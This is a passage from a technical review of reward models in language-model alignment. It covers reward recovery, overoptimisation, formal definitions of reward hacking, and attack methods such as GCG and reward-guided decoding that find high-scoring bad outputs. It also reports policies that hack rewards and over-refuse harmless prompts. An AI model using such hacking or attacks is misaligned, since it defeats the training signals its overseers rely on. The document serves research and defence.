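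Many services return only text, without probabilities. An outsider can still estimate the probability of a one-word answer by counting how often it appears. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for an answer with a probability of 0.8 would usually be within about 0.025 of the true value. Counting fails for long responses because the same one will almost never appear twice. The service's temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, also distorts the result. At a temperature of 0.5, answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 appear about 94% and 6% of the time, which doubles the gap between their log-probabilities.

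### Why implicit rewards generalise poorly

An outsider with the right probabilities can compute an implicit reward for any text, but that reward may not be sensible. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which they call explicit. They trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. The explicit model computed its score with a linear head, and the implicit one used β times the log ratio.

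In a small controlled test, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this preference perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, because training had pushed their scores for the new wordings in the wrong direction.

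Razin and colleagues trace this to how each score changes during training. An update that raises an explicit score moves the head's weights towards the response's vector, and a paraphrase usually has a similar vector, so its score rises too. To raise an implicit score, an update has to make particular tokens more probable. Probabilities for the next token sum to 1, so other tokens become less probable, including synonyms that would fit in the same place. For the simplest case, with a frozen backbone and one-token responses, the researchers prove that training never changes the implicit reward gap between two tokens missing from the training data, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%.

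With realistic data the difference was smaller. After training on general chat comparisons, the explicit models ranked 75% of new pairs correctly and the implicit ones 65%. On paraphrased or translated responses, the figures were 67% and 60%. But on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models ranked 72% correctly and the explicit ones 62%. So the weakness is specific to changes of wording, and the researchers leave open why implicit models sometimes cope better with a change of subject.

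They also tested another explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The test task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the valid route in 99% of new pairs but could not produce any valid routes themselves.

All these implicit models learned directly from preference pairs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives scores for many wordings of its own, which may make the problem milder. Still, someone who extracts an implicit reward to grade other people's text should check it on paraphrases first.

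### Inverse reinforcement learning

An outsider can fit a separate network to the policy's behaviour instead of reading scores off the policy itself. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it has a long history in robotics, where the behaviour often comes from a human demonstrator. With language models, it comes from the trained policy. The outsider collects responses from the trained policy and an earlier version, chooses a form for the reward, and adjusts the reward until the trained policy's responses score higher than the earlier version's. The result is a surrogate reward model built only from samples.

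In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward from the trained models. They used a maximum-margin method, which finds the reward that separates good examples from bad ones as widely as possible. They froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top. If x is the score of a non-toxic text minus the score of a toxic one, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a gap in the wrong direction is weighted twice as heavily. As written, this loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it doesn't fix the scale of the reward.

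The data came from the Jigsaw collection of online comments, with 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences for training and 250 of each for testing. The recovered rewards classified 84.15% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because they measure agreement with the toxicity labels rather than with the reward that trained the policy. Both recovered rewards slightly outperformed the original on the labels, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. In the main experiment as described, each round of fitting also drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from the labelled collection. A linear layer could learn to detect toxicity from those labels without any help from the trained policy. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers used the models' own outputs, but kept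 only the non-toxic ones from the trained policy and the toxic ones from its predecessor. An auditor couldn't sort the outputs that way without already knowing that training targeted toxicity.

The researchers also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% before reinforcement learning to 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. Because the original reward hardly changed the larger model, the similar result there is little evidence that the recovered reward works as well.

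Their most useful result for an auditor is that recovered rewards can perform similarly well yet score texts quite differently. They saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Among eight saved versions with similar performance, some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because each version might reflect a different human preference. That interpretation seems generous, since all eight came from one fitting run on one set of data.

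Members of the same group have since worked on this ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) concentrates the fitting on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) recovers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and where it stays wide, the auditor knows not to trust the inferred reward. The paper uses this uncertainty to flag out-of-distribution prompts.

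### Contrasting two policies

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers the reward without toxicity labels. It assumes that the auditor can sample from the policy both before and after reward training, but has no access to the original reward model.

For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and four from the earlier one, and train a network to pick out the first. The network gives each response a score R, and the probability it assigns to response i is

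exp(R_i) / (exp(R_0) + … + exp(R_4))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct response. In the two-answer example above, suppose the set contains one copy of each answer, one from the trained policy and the other from the reference. The first answer is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference, and the second is 0.4 times as likely, so the chance that the first came from the trained policy is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. To give that probability, the network has to set the two scores 1.39 apart, which is the gap between the log ratios. The best possible classifier therefore recovers the log ratios, up to a constant for each prompt, without seeing any probabilities or computing Z(x).

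The paper starts from the same optimum as the derivation above but drops β when it rearranges the equation to isolate the reward, and the proof in the appendix omits it too. The network learns the reward divided by β. This doesn't affect correlations, which don't depend on scale. But a new policy trained on these scores with the original β would favour high-reward answers too strongly unless the scores were rescaled. With β at 0.1, it would favour the first answer in the example by about a million to one instead of four to one.

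To check the recovered scores, Beigi and colleagues trained policies from Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The correlation of 0.89 with the true rewards given in the abstract is the best of the five. The Spearman correlations, which compare how two models rank the same responses, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that all were at least 0.89. The recovered and original rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs, and their top tenths of responses overlapped by about 91% on average. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling that number brought no further gain.

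This is better evidence of recovery than the toxicity experiments, because the researchers compared the recovered reward with the one used to train the policy. But they knew exactly which earlier policy to compare with, which an outsider often would not. The surrogate also disagreed with the original on one pair in seven, so it could fail to reproduce many of the original's mistakes.

They then trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new policy's responses to those of the original trained policy 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The policy before reward training won only 18% of the time. The new policy's divergence from the original was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the policy before reward training, so by that measure it had closed only about half the gap. These divergences are presumably averages per token, because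 a divergence of 0.046 nats over whole responses could bring the win rate no lower than 35%.

An outsider who only wants to copy the policy doesn't need to recover a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 49.6% when the researchers used the trained policy's responses as the preferred ones. The reason to recover an explicit reward is that an auditor can examine it in detail.

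### From a recovered reward to repairs

The surrogate in *IR³* computes its score by applying a linear head to a final vector h, whose individual entries are rarely interpretable. *IR³* therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates h as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Because the head is linear, the score can also be split into a contribution from each feature. If a response activates a feature for restating the question at strength 2, and that feature has a weight of 0.3, the feature adds 0.6 to the score. The training loss penalises errors in both the rebuilt vector and the rebuilt score, which encourages the autoencoder to learn features that affect the reward.

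Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving its answers. To find the features behind it, the auditor supplies 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem. The method then selects features that raise the reward on these examples and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a policy biased towards long answers, it selected 22 features, in groups such as verbose elaboration, needless caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious policy, it selected 19, mostly stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

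The combined contribution of the selected features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the problem. The better of two simpler signals, the proxy reward and a rule written for the problem, did so 71% to 79% of the time. But the labelled examples define in advance what the auditor is looking for. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the hack.

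They use the selected features to split the recovered reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and propose four ways to train the policy further.

| Repair | How the policy is retrained | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean reward | Maximise the clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial shaping | Subtract a multiple of the hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
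| Constraint | Maximise the clean part while capping the average hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Distillation | Imitate the policy's own best responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The first three use reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the already trained policy. The constraint method raises its penalty whenever the hacking part exceeds the cap, which is typically 10% to 20% of the hacking part's original level. Distillation draws 16 responses per prompt, picks the one with the best score after subtracting the hacking part, and discards it if the hacking part is still too large. It then trains the policy to imitate the remaining responses. Distillation needs 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

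All four did better on these measures than the existing methods in the comparison. The best existing method, InfoRM, reached a gold reward of 3.95 and refused 14.5% of harmless prompts. The repaired policies still refused about 90% of harmful prompts. Suppressing the selected features reduced the bad behaviour, which suggests that they were involved in it. The results don't show how the repairs would affect a hack that has no labelled examples. The repairs also leave the original reward model unchanged, so it would have to be fixed separately.

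### Rebuilding a reward from readable parts

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) start with a simple reward formula rather than a trained model's behaviour. They train a policy on the formula and check whether the policy's score under a large reward model rises along with its score under the formula. They call this reverse reward engineering.

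Their gold reward was StarlingRM-34B, an open reward model with 34 billion parameters. Their formula multiplied three terms. The first was length, measured as the number of words divided by 100. The second was the share of three-word sequences that occur only once, which discouraged repetition. The third was relevance, measured by how closely the answer's vector matches the question's. A 200-word answer with 90% unique sequences and a relevance of 1 would score 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while a 400-word answer with 50% unique sequences and a relevance of 0.8 would score 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. The final version applies this formula only to open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it drops length and rewards similarity to a reference answer.

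The researchers trained policies based on LLaMA-2-7B for up to 5,000 steps and measured both rewards every 500 steps. With length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. With the complete formula, it kept rising. The Spearman correlation between the two rewards during training was then 0.99 on one dataset and 0.97 on another.

These correlations don't show that the formula reproduces the reward model, because each run had only about ten measurements and any two quantities that both rise steadily have a Spearman correlation of 1. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the formula was right 59.5% of the time and StarlingRM 85.1%. The version that didn't treat definite answers separately scored 45.4%, which is worse than guessing, although its correlation during training had been 0.86.

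The trained policies differed too. On one dataset, training on StarlingRM cut the policy's score on a set of standard language tasks from 34.9 to 17.3, while training on the formula left it at 34.9. An auditor who relied on the formula would have missed that side effect. Kim and Seo limit their claims to general helpfulness, where their work shows that rewarding a few readable features can raise this reward model's score considerably, but not that the reward model computes anything like those features.

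### Is a reward that explains the behaviour the objective?

A recovered reward can account for everything a model does without being what the model was trained to maximise. The recovery formula uses the log ratios between two language models. If both models give every response some probability, the second is the exact optimum for those log ratios as a reward, whatever caused the difference between them. Suppose a developer trains a model purely by imitation on a collection of sonnets. Comparing it with its earlier version yields a reward for writing sonnets that fits its behaviour perfectly, even though no reward model was involved in the training.

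The recovered reward also covers only what training changed. If the reference policy flattered users in 90% of its answers and the trained policy does the same, the log ratios assign no reward to flattery, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model has no tendency to flatter. Beigi and colleagues accept a similarly narrow aim, saying their method doesn't have to find the original reward as long as what it finds explains the shift between the two policies and supports repairs.

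A surrogate reward that is wrong in places is still good enough for some purposes. A competitor can use one to train a similar policy, and *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* reports that a reward recovered from an aligned model can be used against that model's safety training.

An auditor who wants to say what a developer rewarded needs evidence that wasn't used to fit the recovered reward. One check is to train a fresh copy of the reference policy on that reward and see whether it picks up the same habits as the developer's model on new kinds of prompt, including unwanted habits such as the lost language skills in the StarlingRM experiment. Passing would still not single out one reward, because several can lead to the same policy. A more direct check needs the developer's help but no access to weights. The auditor submits a few hundred responses on which competing recovered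 rewards disagree, and the developer returns the real reward model's scores.

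## Why does optimising against a reward model expose its errors?

A developer who has the real reward model doesn't need to reconstruct it, but still has to deal with its errors. Those errors matter more once something optimises the score, because a response that the reward model overrates is more likely to be selected than one it underrates. This happens even if the errors are random and average to zero.

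### Selection favours lucky errors

Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and each have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-of-100 response has an expected score of 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of that score. The expected quality is about 1.77, and the rest of the apparent gain is error.

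Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are normal with mean 0 and variances V_q and V_e, then

expected quality = score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

With an error standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, quality would make up 80% of the score, and best-of-100 would give a score of 2.80 and a quality of 2.24. Selecting on quality itself would give a quality of 2.51.

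Under this rule, quality always rises with the score. Best-of-1,000 gives an expected score of 4.58 and a quality of 2.29, so it beats best-of-100 on both. The developer would overestimate the quality but have no reason to stop optimising. In experiments, however, quality eventually falls, so real errors must violate at least one of the assumptions.

### How more selection can lower quality

The assumption that errors are equally large everywhere is weak, because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses and can be badly wrong outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length adds nothing beyond some point.

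Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's responses in the example is of a strange kind that has a quality of −2 but scores 6. Best-of-n almost always picks such a response if one is among the n.

| n | Chance that a strange response is among the n | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | −0.4 |

The table shows overoptimisation, because the score rises all the way down while quality rises and then drops below the policy's original average of about 0.

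Selection can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. With the normal errors above, a response that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected quality is about 0.4, and at a score of 20 it is only about 0.2. Such high scores are far more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. Very strong selection therefore returns responses of roughly average quality, and a KL penalty may not prevent this.

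Gao and colleagues think unfamiliar responses caused most of the decline in their own experiments, but they did not test this against other explanations.

### Measuring the decline

Human labels would have been too expensive for these experiments, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the higher-scoring one, and kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

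They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For small changes KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The gold reward, set to 0 for the original policy, followed a different curve for each method:

| Method | Gold reward | Peak | Gain all lost |
|---|---|---|---|
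| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/2β | d = α/β, at 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | d = exp(α/β), at 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and returns to zero after 25. Best-of-n would reach the peak at about 1,400 samples per prompt and lose the whole gain at about 200 billion.

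The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning law is less well supported, since they chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives. It also can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies, and for reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant while β shrank as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

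Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL alone doesn't measure how much optimisation has been done. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 against a small proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold reward. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado that scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold reward. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

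The set-up probably differs from real training in important ways. The gold reward and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that a human would notice. The labels also had no noise, and the experiment can't capture any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues calculated KL for best-of-n from the formula introduced earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, rather than measuring it. The formula is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)), where u is the share of responses that score below the winner. Because u is the highest of n random draws between 0 and 1, log u averages −1/n. KL is therefore 4.61 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats, for n = 100 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

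*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. The derivation assumes that no response appears twice among the n samples. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, equally likely, and one scores higher. Best-of-100 returns the better one almost every time, which nearly doubles its probability. The divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, but the formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

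If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula's result is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ = one in a million, this bound is about 0.02 nats. The error is therefore tiny for long chatbot answers, but it can be large for one-word answers.

The result also depends on which policy comes first in the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n when the reference policy comes first. The bound is 94 nats for n = 100, which is large because best-of-100 almost never returns the poorer responses that the reference policy often produces.

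### More data and no reward model

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that the reference policy chooses without regard to quality. They then prove that the average gain in quality is at most

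σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt.

The K in the formula limits the gain even for a perfect reward model. In the example above, best-of-100 uses 3.6 nats, so no method with that budget could gain more than 2.69. Selecting on quality itself gained 2.51, and selecting on the noisy score gained 1.77. The other term depends on the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. With p at 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the two limits are equal at a budget of 13.3 nats. Doubling the data raises the budget it can support by only 0.7 nats.

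The model assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses. Real reward models generalise, so the exact budget is doubtful. The formula also describes only the best gain available, not the fall that follows from optimising too far.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 99.0% for log M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not significant, though the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. Noisy labels weakened the fit slightly, to about 95% in the worst case,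 which is below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract. The experiments are strong evidence that gains from more data are slow and roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the square root.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference, although the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Under the weakest KL constraints, policies often performed best after training on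 only a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which formula is correct. The fall may also have a different cause here. DPO never scores new responses during training, so a reward model's errors on them can't be responsible. Rafailov and colleagues argue instead that the preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. The pairs constrain the probabilities of the responses they contain, but probability can still move to responses that appear in none of them.

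### Can any imperfect proxy be safe?

A developer might hope for a reward model that is imperfect but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how much that would require. Let J be a policy's average reward. A proxy and a gold reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′, among those under consideration, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_gold(π) > J_gold(π′)

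Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the gold reward.

Their main theorem assumes a task with finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. If neither of two rewards gives every policy in the set the same average return, the two are unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically.

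The three responses that scored 0, 1 and 3 on a target (here the gold reward) and 0, 2 and 3 on its copy (the proxy) show why. The middle response is one third of the way from worst to best on the gold reward and two thirds of the way on the proxy. An even mixture of the other two is halfway on both, so it beats the middle response on the gold reward but loses to it on the proxy. There will always be some mixture that the two rewards rank differently against a response, unless every response is the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both, in which case the proxy is just the gold reward on a different scale.

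The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, the theorem also applies to the policies within a fixed KL divergence of it, because that set includes all policies very close to the reference.

A proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean any of three rooms, each with a gold reward of 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, because it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic,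 half the time, then gets a higher proxy reward than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 compared with 0) but a lower gold reward (0.5 compared with 1).

Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite set of at least two policies that behave differently, every gold reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a missing condition. If there are only two possible responses, every policy lies on a line between "always the first" and "always the second". The average of any reward that distinguishes the policies either rises or falls along the whole line, so two such rewards must rank the policies identically or in reverse. The corrected theorem excludes such cases. A training run visits only finitely many policies, so an unhackable proxy may exist for that run, but the theorem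 gives no reason to think that a developer's reward model is one.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because their definition counts any disagreement, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. Limited optimisation limits the damage. If quality is normally distributed under the reference policy, the argument behind the K limit also bounds losses, so a policy that has moved K nats can't have lost more than σ√(2K) in average quality. When K is 0.1, the most it can lose is 0.45 standard deviations.

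*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard, which counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the example with strange responses, best-of-1,000 would count as hacking but best-of-100 would not.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. In the example with only normal errors, the score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Adding the strange responses changes about one pair in 500, so accuracy falls to 74.9%. A test with a few thousand pairs couldn't detect the difference, but the quality of the response selected by best-of-1,000 falls from 2.3 to −0.4.

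Experiments also show only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the policy's win rate. For IPO, they found a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

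*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) goes further and reports that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. That experiment covered relevance, factuality and completeness, and used other models to judge the results, so it's weak evidence for preferring less accurate reward models in general. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that a proxy's loss on test data does predict the gold reward it leads to. Proxies with the same test loss gave similar gold rewards under best-of-1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their test responses came from the same policy that best-of-n sampled from, which probably made the test more informative.

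Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score gaps, which reinforcement learning depends on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) questions whether accuracy is enough to judge how well a reward model trains a policy.

Improving a reward model's average test score doesn't guarantee that optimising against it will produce a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on a given test distribution guarantees a good optimised policy. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic test distributions under which the optimised policy can be bad. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

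Suppose a reward model scores single responses to one prompt, the test distribution gives every response a probability of at least q, and the model's average absolute error is ε. The error on any one response is then at most ε/q, because a larger error would push the average above ε by itself. The policy with the highest proxy reward is therefore within 2ε/q of the best possible quality. But q is tiny for a language model. If the rarest response has a probability of 10^−40, the bound is useful only when ε is of a similar size, and no test could establish that ε is so small.

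Suppose the strange responses are the only ones the reward model gets wrong, by 8 points each. They add 0.008 to the average error if they make up one in 1,000 responses, and only 0.000008 if they make up one in a million. In both cases, a policy that fully maximises the score writes only strange responses, as long as no other response scores above 6.

Sparse data can cause a similar failure before any optimisation begins. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which one response appears in only one comparison. If a noisy label reverses that comparison, the fitted reward leads the policy to a worse response.

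These are worst-case results for a policy that maximises the score completely. If one in 1,000 of the policy's responses were strange, best-of-16 would return a strange response on about 1.6% of prompts, or about 0.0016% if one in a million were. With so little optimisation, most bad responses stay hidden because they are rare, but their rarity doesn't protect against someone who searches for them on purpose.

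## How are high-scoring bad outputs found on purpose?

An attacker needs a bad response that the reward model scores highly. Searching only for high scores often finds good responses, because the reward model is usually right. Attack methods differ in how they keep the response bad and in how much access they need.

| Method | Access to the target | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | None, or scores to choose among edits | Changes the words or style of an existing answer |
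| Gradient-guided token search | Weights | Swaps tokens in a string where a swap should raise the score |
| Reward-guided decoding | Scores | Chooses each new token partly by its effect on the score |
| Trained attacker | Scores, in large numbers | Trains a policy to write adversarial outputs |

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on process reward models in much the same way. The most successful attacks described here need access only to scores, so more access doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful.

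### Rewording an existing answer

Small edits work well against classifiers. If a spam filter blocks every message with a spam probability above 50%, an edit that lowers a message's probability from 52% to 49% gets it through, even though it is still spam. The classifier attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) add ten tokens to the end of a text. In the simplest version, the attacker replaces all ten with random tokens each round and stops at the first wrong answer.

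A reward model outputs a score and has no decision boundary to cross. Swapping a few synonyms might raise a response's score by 0.1, but the response would be about as good as before. To get a plainly bad response, the attacker has to make it much worse without lowering its score, but edits that preserve meaning mostly preserve quality too.

Bukharin and colleagues tried two attacks designed for classifiers. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. StyleAdv rewrites the text in another style, and they used five, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose. They generated dozens of versions of each response and selected by the change in score. An edited response met the basic criterion if it scored above the original on the target model and below it on the gold reward. The strict criterion also required a gold reward far below average. On test prompts in their synthetic set-up, TextFooler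 met the basic criterion 18.8% of the time and never met the strict one. StyleAdv met neither criterion. The researchers add that both attacks date from when the usual targets were weaker models such as BERT. Tiwari and colleagues also found that rephrasing or padding a solution rarely moved a process reward model's score by as much as 0.1.

Edits work better if the answer is already bad, because the attacker then only has to raise its score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, started from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and looked for versions of the rejected one that scored above the preferred one. They could find these versions by perturbing the rejected response at random or by asking a larger language model to change a chosen attribute of it.

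### Following the gradient

Someone who has the weights can calculate which changes to a text should raise its score. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers first developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts with a string of fixed length and uses the gradient to estimate how the score would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position. The estimate is rough because it holds only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The attacker uses it to shortlist swaps, then scores a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

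Shortlisting tokens saves a great deal of work. A ten-token string and a vocabulary of 128,000 allow 1.28 million single-token swaps. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) compares its method with a GCG attack on model judges that scores only 128 candidates per round, drawn from 256 shortlisted tokens per position.

Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to search for high-scoring answers to their questions about the greatest, best and worst thing ever. They targeted a reward model with 2 billion parameters. The highest score among all one-token answers to the "greatest" question was 4.6. GCG found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, made up of a single positive word with formatting marks around it. Longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" reached 9.7. Many of the strings were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. Answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well for both the best and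 the worst thing.

Few of these strings are clearly adversarial outputs. A positive word is a reasonable answer to the first question, and the researchers didn't check the strings against a gold reward. GCG only maximises the score, so the attacker has to keep the response bad by other means, for example by starting from a wrong solution and changing only a few tokens at the end.

The search is easier if the attacker doesn't need real tokens. Tiwari and colleagues substantially raised a process reward model's scores for a batch of flawed solutions by adding one optimised vector, whereas their search over real tokens used up to 100 tokens. But that vector doesn't correspond to any text, so an outsider couldn't submit it to a service. *AdvJudge-Zero* points out that even real tokens found using gradients may be far from anything a language model would write.

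### Steering a policy with the score

An attacker who has only scores can use them to steer a language model as it writes. Pathmanathan and Huang first train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, they take the policy's k most probable next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

r(x, response so far + token) + α · log π_bad(token)

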